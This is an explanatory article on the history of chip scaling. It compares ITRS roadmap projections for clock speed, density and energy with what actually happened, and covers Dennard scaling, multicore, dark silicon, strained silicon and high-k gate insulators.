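# Jumps or smooth curves in chip progress: what the ITRS roadmaps predicted, what happened, and what it means for forecasting compute

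## How chips improve, and what the roadmaps were for

Computer chips have improved for more than fifty years, mainly because manufacturers have kept fitting more and smaller transistors onto each piece of silicon. Since 1992 the semiconductor industry has also published a joint plan of what it will need to continue this progress over about the next fifteen years. The best-known version is the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), whose last edition is dated 2015. The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS) has continued it since 2016.

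The old roadmaps record what engineers expected and when they expected it, so readers can check two common descriptions of chip progress against them. One is that progress comes in jumps, when factories adopt a new material or transistor shape, and the other is that it follows a smooth exponential curve on which single inventions hardly show. Which description fits depends a good deal on the quantity measured.

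### Transistors and four measures of progress

A transistor is an electrically controlled switch. In the type that nearly all digital chips use, current flows from a terminal called the source to another called the drain, through a strip of silicon called the channel. An electrode called the gate sits above the channel, separated from it by a thin insulating layer. A voltage on the gate draws charge carriers into the channel, which lets current flow. Without that voltage, the channel barely conducts. CMOS, the standard technology for logic chips, pairs two complementary types of this transistor so that a circuit draws little current except while it switches.

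Engineers track at least four properties of the resulting chips:

- Transistor density is the number of transistors per square millimetre.
- Clock speed is the number of cycles per second at which a processor steps through its work.
- Energy per operation is what a circuit spends on one switching event or one calculation.
- Cost per computation is what a buyer pays for a given amount of calculation. It depends on the other three and also on factory costs, design and profit margins.

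The roadmaps treated these properties separately. *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Executive Summary* (2001) lists components per chip, cost per function, clock rate and battery life as separate trends. The last ITRS edition set a goal for each property at every new generation, with generations ideally two to three years apart. HPCwire reported the goals as a frequency gain of roughly 30 percent at constant energy, at least 50 percent less energy per switching event, and at least 50 percent less area. The cost of a wafer, the silicon disc on which a factory makes many chips at once, was to rise by no more than 25 percent. If a chip takes up half its former area on a wafer that costs 25 percent more, it costs 0.5 × 1.25 = 0.625 times as much as before. That is a saving of 37.5 percent, in line with the ITRS goal of 35 to 40 percent per chip.

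Even if everything goes to plan, the four measures improve at different rates. After five such generations, a chip would have 32 times as many transistors per square millimetre but run only 3.7 times as fast.

### Moore's law

All four are popularly called Moore's law. Gordon Moore, then at the chipmaker Fairchild, made a narrower observation in the magazine *Electronics* in April 1965. He was responding to doubt about whether putting many components on one chip made economic sense. If each transistor has a 90 percent chance of working, and failures are independent, a chip with eight of them has only a 43 percent chance of working. But failures are not independent. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* explains that defects are scattered over the wafer like paint splatter, so two adjacent transistors run about the same risk as one.

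There is still a number of components per chip that makes each component cheapest. With too few, the manufacturer wastes money on packaging and wiring, and with too many, defects ruin too many chips. Moore observed that this number had been doubling about every year, and he expected the doubling to continue for the time being. His line passes through 8 components in 1962 and 8,192 in 1972. He had little evidence for it. IEEE Spectrum counts five plotted points, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks accepts only four, because the 1959 point represents a single component, not an integrated circuit. Brooks also notes that Moore counted all components, whereas later versions of the law usually count only transistors.

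New Electronics' *A question of scale* recounts that in a 1975 speech Moore settled on a doubling every two years. A third figure, 18 months, comes from his Intel colleague David House, who was describing computing speed. People also came to use it for the component count, as ITRS did in 2001. The choice matters for extrapolation because over ten years, doubling every 12 months gives a factor of 1,024, every 18 months about 100, and every 24 months 32.

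Moore's law concerns the number of components on a chip and their cost. It doesn't cover speed or energy, and it isn't strictly about density, since a manufacturer can also raise the count by making bigger chips. In September 2022 Jensen Huang, the head of the AI-chip designer Nvidia, called the law dead, while Pat Gelsinger, then the head of Intel, called it "alive and well". The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* tentatively attributes the disagreement to loose use of the term.

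### Dennard scaling

A different rule, which Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM published in 1974, explains why smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. Suppose designers divide every dimension of a transistor, including the thickness of the insulator, by a factor k, and divide the voltage by k as well. The electric field, which is the voltage per unit of distance, then stays the same, and the device behaves as it did before.

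The gate and the channel form a capacitor, whose capacitance C is proportional to its area divided by the thickness of the insulator. The area shrinks by k² and the thickness by k, so C falls by k. The transistor's current also falls by k. To switch the next transistor, this current has to move a charge equal to C times the voltage V, and that charge falls by k². The delay is the charge divided by the current, so it falls by k, and the clock frequency f can rise by k.

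The power that a switching transistor uses is P = CV²f. After the shrink it becomes

(C/k) × (V/k)² × (kf) = CV²f / k².

Each transistor uses 1/k² as much power, and k² times as many fit into the same area, so power per unit of area does not change and the chip gets no hotter. One generation usually uses k = 1.4, close to the square root of two, because that doubles the density.

| Quantity | Change | With k = 1.4 |
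|---|---|---|
| Length, width, insulator thickness | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Voltage | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Capacitance | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Delay | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Clock frequency | k | 1.4 |
| Transistors per unit of area | k² | 1.96 |
| Power per transistor | 1/k² | 0.51 |
| Energy per switching event (CV²) | 1/k³ | 0.36 |
| Power per unit of area | none | 1 |

If the voltage stays fixed while the dimensions shrink and the frequency still rises by a factor of k, power per transistor is (C/k) × V² × (kf), the same as before. With 1.96 times as many transistors in the same area, the heat per square millimetre nearly doubles in one generation. Chipmakers reached the limit on heat in the mid-2000s, and clock speeds stopped rising.

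Paolo Gargini, a former director of technology strategy at Intel who chaired the ITRS and then the IRDS, has argued that people confused Dennard's rule with Moore's law because both relied on shrinking for so long. *The Gargini Roadmap for Semiconductors* (McLellan, 2017) reports a talk in which he distinguished them. Dennard's rule requires smaller dimensions, while Moore's law requires only more components per chip at an acceptable cost. Makers of flash memory have added components by stacking memory cells in layers, even with larger features than before.

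### Node names and real dimensions

The industry calls each manufacturing generation a node and names it in nanometres. The number in the name once matched physical dimensions on the chip. Until well into the 1990s, the gate length and the half-pitch of the tightest metal wiring (half the distance between the centres of neighbouring wires) were practically equal, so one number could indicate both speed and density. Each generation cut that number to about 70 percent of its previous value, which roughly halved the area of a circuit (0.7² = 0.49).

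IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2020 Edition Executive Summary* (2020), from the engineers' association that now hosts the roadmap, describes the later history. In the 1990s, chipmakers competing on speed began to cut gate length to 60 percent of its previous value with each generation, faster than they shrank the wiring. Some companies then averaged the two dimensions to get a more impressive name, and some later used gate length alone. Eventually each new name was set at 70 percent of the previous one, whatever the dimensions were. By 2020, chips sold as "5 nm" had a metal half-pitch of 18 nm. If the half-pitch had been 5 nm and everything else had shrunk in proportion, about thirteen times as many transistors would have fitted in the same area.

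IEEE's remedy was to label generations by two physical distances, the gate pitch (G) and the tightest metal pitch (M). The 2020 generation is G48M36, and the roadmap listed G40M16 for 2028. The product of the two pitches is a rough guide to the area of a transistor, and it falls by a factor of 2.7 between those generations. The industry's names for them, "5" and "1.5", are a naming convention, and a forecaster who relied on them would infer a factor of eleven. Neither figure is the true gain in density, because designers also save area by rearranging circuits. For this reason, New Electronics reports, Philip Wong of Stanford University and colleagues have argued that engineers should judge a generation by its effective density and pay less attention to the footprint of individual transistors.

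### From the NTRS to the IRDS

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade body for American chipmakers, coordinated the first roadmap after a workshop in 1991. Editions of this National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (NTRS) came out in 1992, 1994 and 1997. Chipmaking depends on many specialised suppliers of machines and materials, and a new lithography tool is of little use if the matching chemicals arrive three years later. The roadmap gave suppliers a common timetable, so each knew what the others were aiming for.

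A national roadmap had become too narrow because manufacturing had spread across the world and because, between 1994 and 1997, the roadmap's writers identified limits in the transistor's materials and structure that they thought the American industry could not overcome alone. In April 1998 the association invited its counterparts in Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to join. The five regions revised the 1997 tables that year and produced the first full ITRS in 1999. New editions followed in odd years, with updates in between. In *ITRS-2001 Overview* (2002), Andrew Kahng, then chair of the roadmap's design group, counted more than 800 individual contributors to the 2001 edition.

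By 2012 the committee had concluded that the format no longer suited the industry. Makers of phones and other systems were now deciding what chips they wanted and ordering them from contract manufacturers, so a plan that worked upwards from the transistor was much less useful. The 2013 edition was the last in the old format. A reorganised version, ITRS 2.0, was dated 2015, and in May 2016 IEEE took over the work as the IRDS. IEEE's *IRDS Roadmap* lists editions up to a 2025 update.

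The IRDS committee represents fewer regions than the roadmap committee did in 2001, when it included all five chipmaking regions. *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues* (Gargini, 2023) names IRDS committee members only from Europe, Japan and the United States, and none from Taiwan or South Korea, where the leading manufacturers TSMC and Samsung are based. Companies from those two countries may still contribute to individual chapters.

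### Targets and forecasts

The roadmap's writers assumed that the cost per function would continue to fall by about 25 percent a year, and worked backwards to what the industry needed, in the words of the 2001 summary, "to continue to stay on Moore's Law and the other trends". They used models of typical products to turn that aim into numbers. *The ITRS MPU and SOC System Drivers*, a paper on the 2013 edition, describes how models of a microprocessor and a system-on-chip, which combines several functions on one piece of silicon, determined the requirements for transistors, wiring, lithography and testing. The writers set out the requirements in tables with a column for each year and a row for each property.

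Some table cells held values for which companies were already developing a solution. A cell was red if nobody knew a solution that a factory could use, and engineers called a run of red cells the "Red Brick Wall". In 2001, most of the red areas began within the next five years. The ITRS warned that readers tended to treat every number as certain, whatever its colour, and called this "a serious mistake".

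A roadmap target is therefore the value that has to be reached by a given year if the trend is to continue, not a forecast of what will happen. The roadmap's publishers have not always kept to this distinction. The foreword of the 2001 edition says the document "predicts the main trends", and IEEE's *What is the IRDS?* defines the IRDS as "a set of predictions". Yet IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS) 2024 Edition* (2024) describes the chapter on logic and memory as a list of requirements.

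This makes the roadmap's record hard to score. When density stays on trend and matches the tables, the roadmap deserves little credit, because its writers assumed the trend from the start. When a target is missed, the industry may have failed, or it may have found another way to the same end. *the pace of progress 4 years later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that later IRDS editions push back several targets, and that the editors link slower shrinking of pitches to better circuit layout and advanced packaging. Publishing the roadmap also affects the outcome, since suppliers can organise their work around its dates.

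Roadmap entries are more informative where the trend did not dictate them. These entries predicted which material or structure would come next, in what year, and how much it would improve speed or energy use. IEEE claims a strong record on predicting materials and structures. According to the 2020 summary, the 1998 programme clearly set out a move to strained silicon, high-k insulators and FinFETs, and manufacturers delivered them in 2003, 2007 and 2011. But IEEE runs the roadmap and gave this account in retrospect, and it left out the dates in the early editions, which are needed for a fair test.

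### Gargini's three eras

Gargini divides the history of chip scaling into three eras, and the 2020 summary follows his scheme. In the 2017 talk he dated geometrical scaling from 1975 to 2003, equivalent scaling from 2003 to 2021, and what he calls "3D power scaling" from 2021 onwards.

Under geometrical scaling, engineers shrank the same basic transistor and gained the benefits Dennard had described. Under equivalent scaling, they responded to the limits the NTRS had found by changing the transistor's materials and shape, for example with high-k insulators and FinFETs, to obtain gains that shrinking alone no longer gave. Major changes to the transistor had been about 25 years apart, and the international programme of 1998 aimed to cut that interval by more than half. The third era adds layers, so the number of devices can keep growing after their width and length stop shrinking.

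The boundaries between eras are less sharp than the dates suggest. Even in the geometrical era, the industry moved from bipolar transistors through two simpler kinds of field-effect transistor to CMOS, "without breaking step" in McLellan's words. The 2021 date was a forecast when Gargini gave it. Flash makers had announced layered products by 2014, while the 2020 IRDS table has no stacked layers of transistors in mainstream logic until 2031.

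Gargini and his colleagues explain the steady trend as the result of one scaling method succeeding another. In ITRS's *Looking to the Future*, a text from the ITRS 2.0 report, they complain that casual observers have repeatedly mistaken the end of one method for the end of Moore's law. The history of component counts supports their view up to the time they were writing, but it doesn't guarantee that a successor will always be ready. Their argument also applies only to the number of components, since no successor method kept clock speed on its old path.

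### Three meanings of "discrete"

Someone who calls chip progress discrete may be making any of three claims, and the evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that the inputs change in steps. A factory either uses a high-k insulator or does not. This is clearly true of many transitions, and it is often all that "inflection" means in a roadmap. The 2020 IRDS table has rows called "inflection" for patterning, channel material, process technology and stacking, and the entries are names of techniques. In business, the word can mean a time when a company's fundamentals are about to change, a sense that ACM Ubiquity's *The 50-year Inflection Point* (2019) takes from Andrew Grove of Intel. In mathematics, an inflection point is where the curvature of a line changes sign. A new material can be an inflection in the roadmap's sense without changing the shape of any curve.

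The other two claims concern the output, meaning a measured quantity such as density or energy per operation. Call it y, and suppose that it grows exponentially, so that its logarithm follows a straight line, log y = a + gt, where t is time and g is the growth rate. A transition takes place at time T. Afterwards the line is

log y = a + J + gt + d(t − T).

If J is above zero, the quantity has made a level jump. If d is not zero, its growth rate has changed, which is a slope change. A quantity can show both changes at once, or neither.

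A one-time jump and a change in growth rate affect forecasts very differently. If a quantity keeps doubling every two years, a one-time twofold jump puts it two years ahead of schedule, and a forecast that missed the jump is too low by a factor of two in every later year. If the doubling time instead lengthens to three years, the quantity grows 16-fold in twelve years rather than 64-fold. A forecast based on the old trend is then too high by a factor of four, and the error continues to grow.

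Measuring J takes some care because new generations arrive about every two years, which makes any plot of individual products look like a staircase. A doubling of density from one generation to the next is part of the ordinary trend. A gain counts as a level jump only if it is well above the usual step for that quantity.

A transition can be important even if the curve stays smooth. ITRS defined equivalent scaling in 2001 as the use of new materials to obtain electrical performance "similar to the historical trends", so a successful transition keeps both J and d close to zero. Its effect should be measured against the path the quantity would have taken if factories had kept the old material, where growth might have slowed sharply.

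## Clock speed: the roadmap's largest miss

Until the early 2000s, processor clock speeds roughly doubled with each chip generation. Then they almost stopped rising, while transistor density kept growing. As late as 2005, the ITRS projected a clock speed of 23 GHz for 2013, but processors on sale in 2014 ran at about 4 GHz.

### Why the supply voltage stopped falling

Dennard's rule keeps the heat per square millimetre constant only if the supply voltage falls in proportion to the transistor's dimensions. The threshold voltage, the gate voltage at which a transistor starts to conduct, limits how far the supply voltage can fall. The margin between the two determines how much current flows, and so how fast a circuit switches. To lower the supply voltage without losing speed, engineers therefore have to lower the threshold too.

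The difficulty is that a transistor below its threshold is not fully off. The gate controls an energy barrier between the source and the channel, and some electrons always have enough thermal energy to cross it. Engineers call the resulting current subthreshold leakage. It falls exponentially as the barrier gets higher, and one volt on the gate can change the barrier by one electronvolt at most. In the best case, the leakage of a switched-off transistor follows

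I ∝ 10^(−Vt/S), where S = (kT/q) × ln 10.

Here Vt is the threshold voltage, k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and q is the charge of an electron. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, kT/q is 26 millivolts and S is 60 millivolts. Lowering the threshold by 60 millivolts lets ten times as much current leak. Real transistors have a larger S, so they need a higher threshold to shut off equally well. The formula contains no length or thickness, so shrinking a transistor does not lower the 60-millivolt limit.

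If the threshold is 0.4 volts, one Dennard step lowers it by 120 millivolts to 0.28 volts, and an ideal transistor then leaks 100 times as much. The next step, to about 0.2 volts, multiplies the leakage by another 25. Designers could tolerate such increases while leakage was a tiny part of a chip's power. *The Future of Microprocessors* (Borkar and Chien, 2011) explains that leakage became a substantial part of that power, so the threshold could fall no further and even had to rise. Current also leaked through the gate insulator, but this was a separate problem that new materials later eased. *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era* (Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues, 2013) dates the end of Dennard scaling to the 90 nm node, which reached production around 2004.

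Chipmakers had not followed Dennard's rule strictly even before that. According to ITRS's *System Drivers* (2003), each generation had cut the supply voltage to 0.85 of its previous value instead of 0.7, and had doubled the clock instead of raising it 1.4 times. With twice as many transistors per unit of area and 0.7 times the capacitance in each, power density changes by

2 × 0.7 × 0.85² × 2 = 2.0.

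Heat per square millimetre was therefore doubling each generation during the years when clock speeds rose fastest, and this could continue only until cooling became too expensive. Clock speeds had levelled off near 4 GHz by December 2006, when Naffziger reviewed the situation for the chipmaker AMD in *High Performance Processors in a Power Limited World*. He named power limits as a cause.

### How ITRS projected the clock

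A processor splits its work into a series of stages, called a pipeline, and moves the work on by one stage at each tick of the clock. The time between ticks has to be long enough for signals to pass through all the logic gates in a stage. ITRS measured this time in units of one standard delay, that of an inverter (the simplest logic gate) driving a load four times its own. If a stage takes n such delays and each lasts a time τ, the clock frequency is

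f = 1/(n × τ).

Up to the 2000 edition, ITRS assumed that clock frequency, f, would double in each generation. Faster transistors, which shortened the gate delay τ, supplied a factor of 1.4, or 17 percent a year. Designers supplied the other factor of 1.4 by dividing the work into more and shorter stages, which reduced n, the number of gate delays per clock cycle. It fell from 32 at the 180 nm node to between 24 and 26 at 130 nm.

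This second source of speed was bound to run out. ITRS noted in 2003 that circuits cannot generate a well-formed clock pulse with a period below six to eight delays, and that the storage elements between stages take up two or three delays of each period. ITRS had assumed in its 2001 edition that n would stop falling at 16. In 2003 it lowered that floor to 12, which by itself raised the long-term clock projections by a third. Once n reached the floor, clock speed would rise only as fast as transistor speed.

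Even that was a demanding assumption. ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2005) projected a clock of 9.3 GHz in 2007 and 73 GHz in 2020, or growth of 17.2 percent a year. ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2007) kept the 17 percent for transistors but cut the clock's growth to about 8 percent, citing the recent slowdown and the need to keep a chip within an affordable 200 watts. It also lowered the clock for 2007 to 4.7 GHz, about half the earlier figure. The 2011 edition reduced growth again, to about 4 percent a year, although it also measured the clock differently.

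The 2007 revision left most of the surrounding figures alone. These are the entries for 2014 in the two editions:

| Entry for 2014 | 2005 edition | 2007 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | 28.4 GHz | 7.9 GHz |
| Transistors per cm², high-performance processors | 1,798 million | 1,798 million |
| Supply voltage, high-performance processors | 0.9 V | 0.9 V |
| Maximum power, high-performance processors | 198 W | 198 W |
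| Cost per transistor, mid-range processors | 1.2 microcents | 1.2 microcents |

The projected clock speed fell by 72 percent, while the projections for density and cost per transistor did not change. The power limit of 198 watts was already in the 2005 tables, but the writers had not applied it to the clock. The 2005 edition projected that between 2008 and 2020 the clock speed would rise 6.7-fold and the supply voltage would fall only from 1.0 to 0.7 volts, with no increase in maximum power.

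### The projections against reality

Erik DeBenedictis, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories and a member of ITRS since 2005, compared the clock speeds predicted in three editions of the roadmap with the fastest clock he found on the price-comparison site Pricewatch in 2014. The comparison appears in his interview with Luke Muehlhauser, *Erik DeBenedictis on supercomputing* (Muehlhauser, 2014). The first row below adds a figure that Kahng reproduced from the 2001 edition in his overview.

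| Edition | Year projected | Projected clock | Multiple of 4.0 GHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 2013 | 19.3 GHz | 4.8 |
| 2003 | 2013 | 22.9 GHz | 5.7 |
| 2003 | 2015 | 33.4 GHz | 8.4 |
| 2005 | 2014 | 28.4 GHz | 7.1 |
| 2007 | 2014 | 7.91 GHz | 2.0 |

The tables in ITRS's 2007 edition confirm the 7.91 GHz value for 2014 and give 7.34 GHz for 2013. A retail listing is a rough measure of the state of the art, but the projections would be too high even against a faster chip. The 2005 projection is 5.7 times the speed of a 5 GHz processor.

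The projections did not improve as the slowdown approached. The 2003 edition was less accurate than the 2001 edition because it used a lower floor for n. The 2005 tables list 22.98 GHz for 2013 and 33.4 GHz for 2015, nearly the same as in the 2003 edition, although chipmakers had begun turning away from higher clock speeds by then. Even the 2007 edition's projection for seven years ahead was twice the actual speed, because clock speeds hardly grew.

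Clock speed growth dropped from about 40 percent a year, or a doubling every two years, to almost nothing, with no sudden jump in clock speed itself.

### Whether the industry saw it coming

Engineers had known about the physics for thirty years. Dennard and his colleagues warned in their 1974 paper that subthreshold behaviour "does not scale as desired". In 1995 Bijan Davari, Dennard and Ghavam Shahidi discussed the "nonscalability" of the threshold voltage in guidelines for designing transistors up to 2004. They expected leakage to remain manageable until then, close to when scaling broke down. The 2001 edition of the roadmap covered both subthreshold leakage and leakage through the gate insulator.

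By 2003, ITRS had also calculated that chips built with existing techniques would exceed their packages' power limits by a factor of nearly four by 2018, the end of the roadmap. It expected processors to contain several cores, each a complete processing unit, and the number of cores to double with each node. DeBenedictis dates the roadmap's adjustment to multicore chips to 2007, but the multicore model predates the new clock figures by at least four years.

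The roadmap had not linked the power problem to its clock projection. Its 2003 list of reasons why clocks could not keep doubling mentioned heat, but only as an argument against very deep pipelines. The 2007 chapter on system drivers added "the additional limitation from maximum allowable power dissipation", and the projected growth rate fell by half.

The roadmap's method helps explain the delay. ITRS explained in 2003 that its specialists had taken past clock trends as requirements for future transistors. To meet those requirements, they specified fast transistors with very thin insulators and large leakage currents, which made the power problem worse. The clock figures stayed high because other groups of specialists used them as inputs, and nobody had yet made them depend on the power limit.

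### Targets or forecasts

Defenders of the roadmap can reply that the clock figures were targets, so missing them shows only that the industry aimed high. ITRS wrote in 2005 that semiconductor companies often used its main tables as goals to reach ahead of schedule. According to *Chip Industry Entering New Era* (2005), Bob Doering of Texas Instruments, who represented American chipmakers on the roadmap committee, described that year's proposal as "significantly more aggressive" than earlier ones on several measures.

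Dennard leaned towards this view in his reply to an email about the 2007 revisions. He would not comment on "wishful thinking vs hard facts", but added that "Betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game." It can make sense for a chipmaker to plan for a clock speed that chips will probably never reach, because wrongly planning for a trend to continue wastes some research money, whereas wrongly planning for it to end may lose the company its place in the industry.

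The reply has some force for entries ten or more years ahead, but less for 2007, because a 9.3 GHz target set in 2005 left hardly any time to design a new processor. It also conflicts with the ITRS's own wording, since the stated purpose of the clock tables in both 2005 and 2007 was to "forecast" frequency trends. When the writers lowered the growth rate, one of their two reasons was that actual clocks had slowed down, which is a reason to correct a forecast but not to abandon a requirement.

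Kahng had already listed "requirement" versus "prediction" as an unresolved tension in the roadmap in 2002. The distinction makes little difference here for forecasting compute, because the clock tables were a poor guide to likely speeds whether they were read as requirements or predictions. The written warnings about power in the same editions were a better guide.

### Who forced the turn to multicore

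From 2004 onwards, chipmakers used their growing supply of transistors to put more cores on each chip. This saves power if the cores can run at a lower voltage. In an example from Naffziger, two cores replace one, and each runs at 0.85 times the original voltage and frequency. Together they do about 1.7 times as much work, and he put their power at the same level as before. The formula CV²f gives 2 × 0.85³ = 1.23 times as much power, so his figure is a little low. Keeping power equal requires a factor of 0.79, which gives about 1.6 times as much work.

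The trick works only while the voltage can still fall. If a chip already runs at the lowest voltage its circuits tolerate, two cores must each run at half speed to use no more power than one core at full speed, so the gain disappears. Programs also have to divide their work between the cores. Naffziger calculated that if 10 percent of a program has to run in sequence, eight cores lose 41 percent of their ideal speedup. They run the program 4.7 times as fast as one core.

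DeBenedictis and Muehlhauser disagreed about who caused this change. DeBenedictis said that "customers rebelled" after processors reached 4 GHz and more than 200 watts in the early 2000s. Buyers insisted on lower power even if it made software harder to write, while the industry, as represented by ITRS, kept promising higher clocks until 2007. Muehlhauser had usually heard, and had also read in the National Academies report *The Future of Computing Performance*, that manufacturers had seen the power problem coming for years and realised that adding cores was the quickest way to keep performance on its trend. DeBenedictis held that both accounts were true, because the industry's projections had changed along the way.

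The roadmap contains evidence for both. The multicore model of 2003 supports Muehlhauser, since the industry was planning for many cores before most buyers could have demanded them. But the market survey in the same chapter described the power of computers as "flat to decreasing", with cost as a driving force, which fits DeBenedictis's claim that buyers did not want hotter machines. ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003), however, raises the allowed power of a high-performance processor from 149 watts in 2003 to 300 watts in 2018. The 2005 edition held it at 198 watts from 2008 onwards.

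DeBenedictis offered no sales figures or statements from buyers, so his "rebellion" remains an inference. The two accounts are also closer than they look, because physics made faster clocks expensive and buyers decided they were too expensive. Leakage determined how much heat a chip produced at a given speed, but the 200-watt limit came from what ITRS considered affordable, which depends on how much buyers will pay for cooling and electricity.

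### Dark silicon

More cores did not solve the underlying problem, because each new generation still added transistors faster than it reduced the energy each one used. Borkar and Chien assumed that in future generations capacitance would fall by 25 percent and voltage by 5 percent, while frequency rose by 15 percent. The energy of one switching event then falls to 0.75 × 0.95² = 0.68 of its previous value, compared with 0.36 under Dennard scaling. If a chip has twice as many transistors and all of them stay equally active, its power changes by

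2 × 0.68 × 1.15 = 1.56.

After two generations, the chip would need 2.4 times the power to run entirely at full speed. With a fixed power budget, only about 41 percent of it could run at full speed at once. The part that has to stay switched off is called dark silicon.

Designers can reduce the dark share by using slower clocks, simpler cores or more memory, which uses much less power than logic. Borkar and Chien considered a 45 nm chip of about 100 square millimetres. Filled entirely with logic, it would hold 75 million transistors and consume almost 90 watts. To stay within the 65 watts of an ordinary desktop processor, designers could use 50 million logic transistors and use the remaining area for six megabytes of memory. This matches a dual-core product from Intel.

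Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues estimated how far such choices could go. They combined transistor projections with measurements of 20 Intel and AMD processors, and searched for the best multicore design for each of a set of highly parallel programs, keeping chip area and power fixed. At the 8 nm node, which they expected in 2018, they estimated that as much as half of the chip could be dark. They projected that performance would rise 7.9-fold between 2008 and 2018 with ITRS's transistor projections and 3.7-fold with more conservative ones. Doubling in each of five generations would have given a 32-fold rise. They thought manufacturers would rather make smaller chips than sell half-dark ones.

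The effect on cost is less clear. DeBenedictis estimated in 2014 that electricity over a computer's lifetime cost about as much as the computer itself. If so, extra transistors are of little use to an owner unless they also save energy. Muehlhauser pointed out that computations per dollar stayed on trend until at least early 2011, although engineers had known about dark silicon since 2010 or earlier. That overlap of a year or so is too short to show whether dark silicon affected the trend.

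The multicore estimates also covered only general-purpose processors and designs resembling graphics chips. Manufacturers can instead fill the spare area with circuits for particular tasks that switch on only when needed. Borkar and Chien reported that circuits built for one algorithm or data format can in some cases be 50 to 500 times as energy-efficient as general-purpose ones. While clock speeds were doubling, software developers had little reason to adapt their programs to such hardware, because ordinary processors might soon overtake it.

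## Strained silicon and high-k gates, 2003–2007

In the early 2000s, transistors also began to waste power because current leaked through the insulator under the gate. The ITRS considered this the most pressing problem in shrinking the basic transistor. It was part of the "red brick wall", the set of requirements that nobody knew how to meet in a factory. Intel got past it by changing materials twice. In 2003 it began to stretch and squeeze the silicon in its transistors, and in 2007 it replaced the materials of both the insulator and the gate. Leakage through the gate fell at least 25-fold, but transistor density doubled, as it had in earlier generations.

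### The red brick wall

In its 1999 edition, ITRS warned that scaling could stop at the 100 nm node by 2005. *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001) moved that date up to 2003 because ITRS had changed its targets. Zeitzoff, Murto and Huff point out in *Future IC fabrication rests on solutions to circuit and device scaling issues* that the projected gate length for 2005 dropped from 65 nm to 32 nm between the two editions. Shorter gates need thinner insulators, so the faster schedule reached the same physical limit sooner.

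The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (1999) already called the gate insulator the "highest risk problem in the front end", the part of the manufacturing process that forms the transistors. The 110 nm node was due in production by 2004, which left very little time to develop a replacement insulator.

A red cell in the tables did not necessarily mean that progress would stop. The 2001 ITRS explained that the industry would eventually reach some of the red values, perhaps late, and would never reach others, either because progress ended or because a workaround made the value irrelevant.

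### Tunnelling through the gate oxide

The capacitance between the gate and the channel is

C = k × ε₀ × A / t.

Here A is the area of the gate, t is the thickness of the insulator and ε₀ is a physical constant. The dielectric constant k describes how strongly a material responds to an electric field, and is 3.9 for silicon dioxide, the traditional insulator. With more capacitance per unit of area, the same voltage draws more charge into the channel and more current flows, so engineers kept making the oxide thinner. *The High-k Solution* (Bohr, Chau and colleagues, 2007), an article by four Intel engineers, gives the oxide's thickness as about 100 nm in early transistors and 1.2 nm, or five atoms, by 2003.

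An electron can cross such a thin layer without enough energy to get over the barrier, which physicists call tunnelling. In quantum mechanics, a wave describes the probability of finding the electron at each point. The wave fades inside the insulator, but if the layer is thin enough, some of it extends to the other side, and the electron sometimes appears there. Because the wave fades roughly exponentially, each atomic layer removed multiplies the leakage current. According to Bohr and colleagues, the leakage first appeared in chips made in 2001 and was about 100 times as strong in processors made two years later.

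Intel then stopped thinning the oxide, which was 1.2 nm thick in both the 90 nm generation of 2003 and the 65 nm generation of 2005. Dennard's rule would have required about 0.8 nm by 2005 and 0.6 nm by 2007. Scaling of this one dimension stopped in 2003, as ITRS had warned.

### Strained silicon

A thinner oxide increases the amount of charge in the channel, whereas strained silicon increases the charge's mobility, the average speed that charge carriers reach in an electric field of a given strength. The carriers are electrons in n-type transistors and holes in p-type transistors. A hole is a missing electron that behaves like a positive charge.

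According to Intel's *Strained Transistors*, strain changes the spacing of the silicon atoms by about 1 percent. This shifts the energy levels in the crystal, so more carriers occupy states in which they accelerate easily, as if they had less mass. They also scatter less often.

Electrons move more easily when the silicon crystal is stretched along the channel, and holes move more easily when it is compressed. At the 90 nm node, Intel therefore strained the two types of transistor differently. It filled the source and drain of p-type transistors with a silicon-germanium alloy. Germanium atoms are larger than silicon atoms, so the alloy squeezes the channel from both ends. Intel covered the n-type transistors with a silicon nitride film that stretches the channel.

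Thompson, Armstrong and colleagues (2004) reported mobility gains of more than 50 percent for holes and 20 percent for electrons in *A 90-nm logic technology featuring strained-silicon*. Drive current, the current a transistor delivers when fully on, rose by about half as much, 25 percent in p-type transistors and 10 percent in n-type ones.

These gains did not push transistors above the trend. Drive current had risen by about 30 percent per generation for many years, and strain supplied part of the usual improvement when the oxide no longer could. The use of strain also grew gradually after the first step. *A 45nm Logic Technology with High-k + Metal Gate Transistors, Strained Silicon*, by Mistry, Allen and colleagues, which Intel presented at the IEDM conference in 2007, reports that the alloy contained 17 percent germanium at the 90 nm node, 23 percent at 65 nm and 30 percent at 45 nm.

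### How a high-k insulator works

The capacitance formula allows a thicker insulator if k rises along with t. Engineers compare materials by their equivalent oxide thickness (EOT), the thickness of silicon dioxide that would give the same capacitance:

EOT = t × 3.9/k.

In the talk that McLellan reported, Gargini gave 3 nm of hafnium oxide as the alternative to an extremely thin silicon oxide. With a k of about 20, this layer acts electrically like 0.6 nm of silicon dioxide (EOT = 3 × 3.9/20 = 0.585 nm), half the thickness at which Intel had stopped. But electrons have to tunnel through 3 nm of material, 2.5 times the thickness of the old oxide.

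Intel's actual insulator fell short of this ideal. It had an EOT of 1.0 nm, although an image that Solid State Technology described suggested a total thickness of 2.5 to 3.0 nm. That total included thin barrier layers above and below the high-k material. Stacked layers behave like capacitors in series, so their equivalent thicknesses add up. Suppose a stack has 2.5 nm of hafnium oxide and 0.5 nm of ordinary silicon oxide. Its EOT is

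2.5 × 3.9/20 + 0.5 = 0.99 nm.

Intel kept its recipe secret, so these layers are only an example, but half a nanometre of ordinary oxide would account for half of the total. Natarajan, Deshpande and colleagues (2008) reported that the next generation improved the EOT only slightly, to 0.9 nm.

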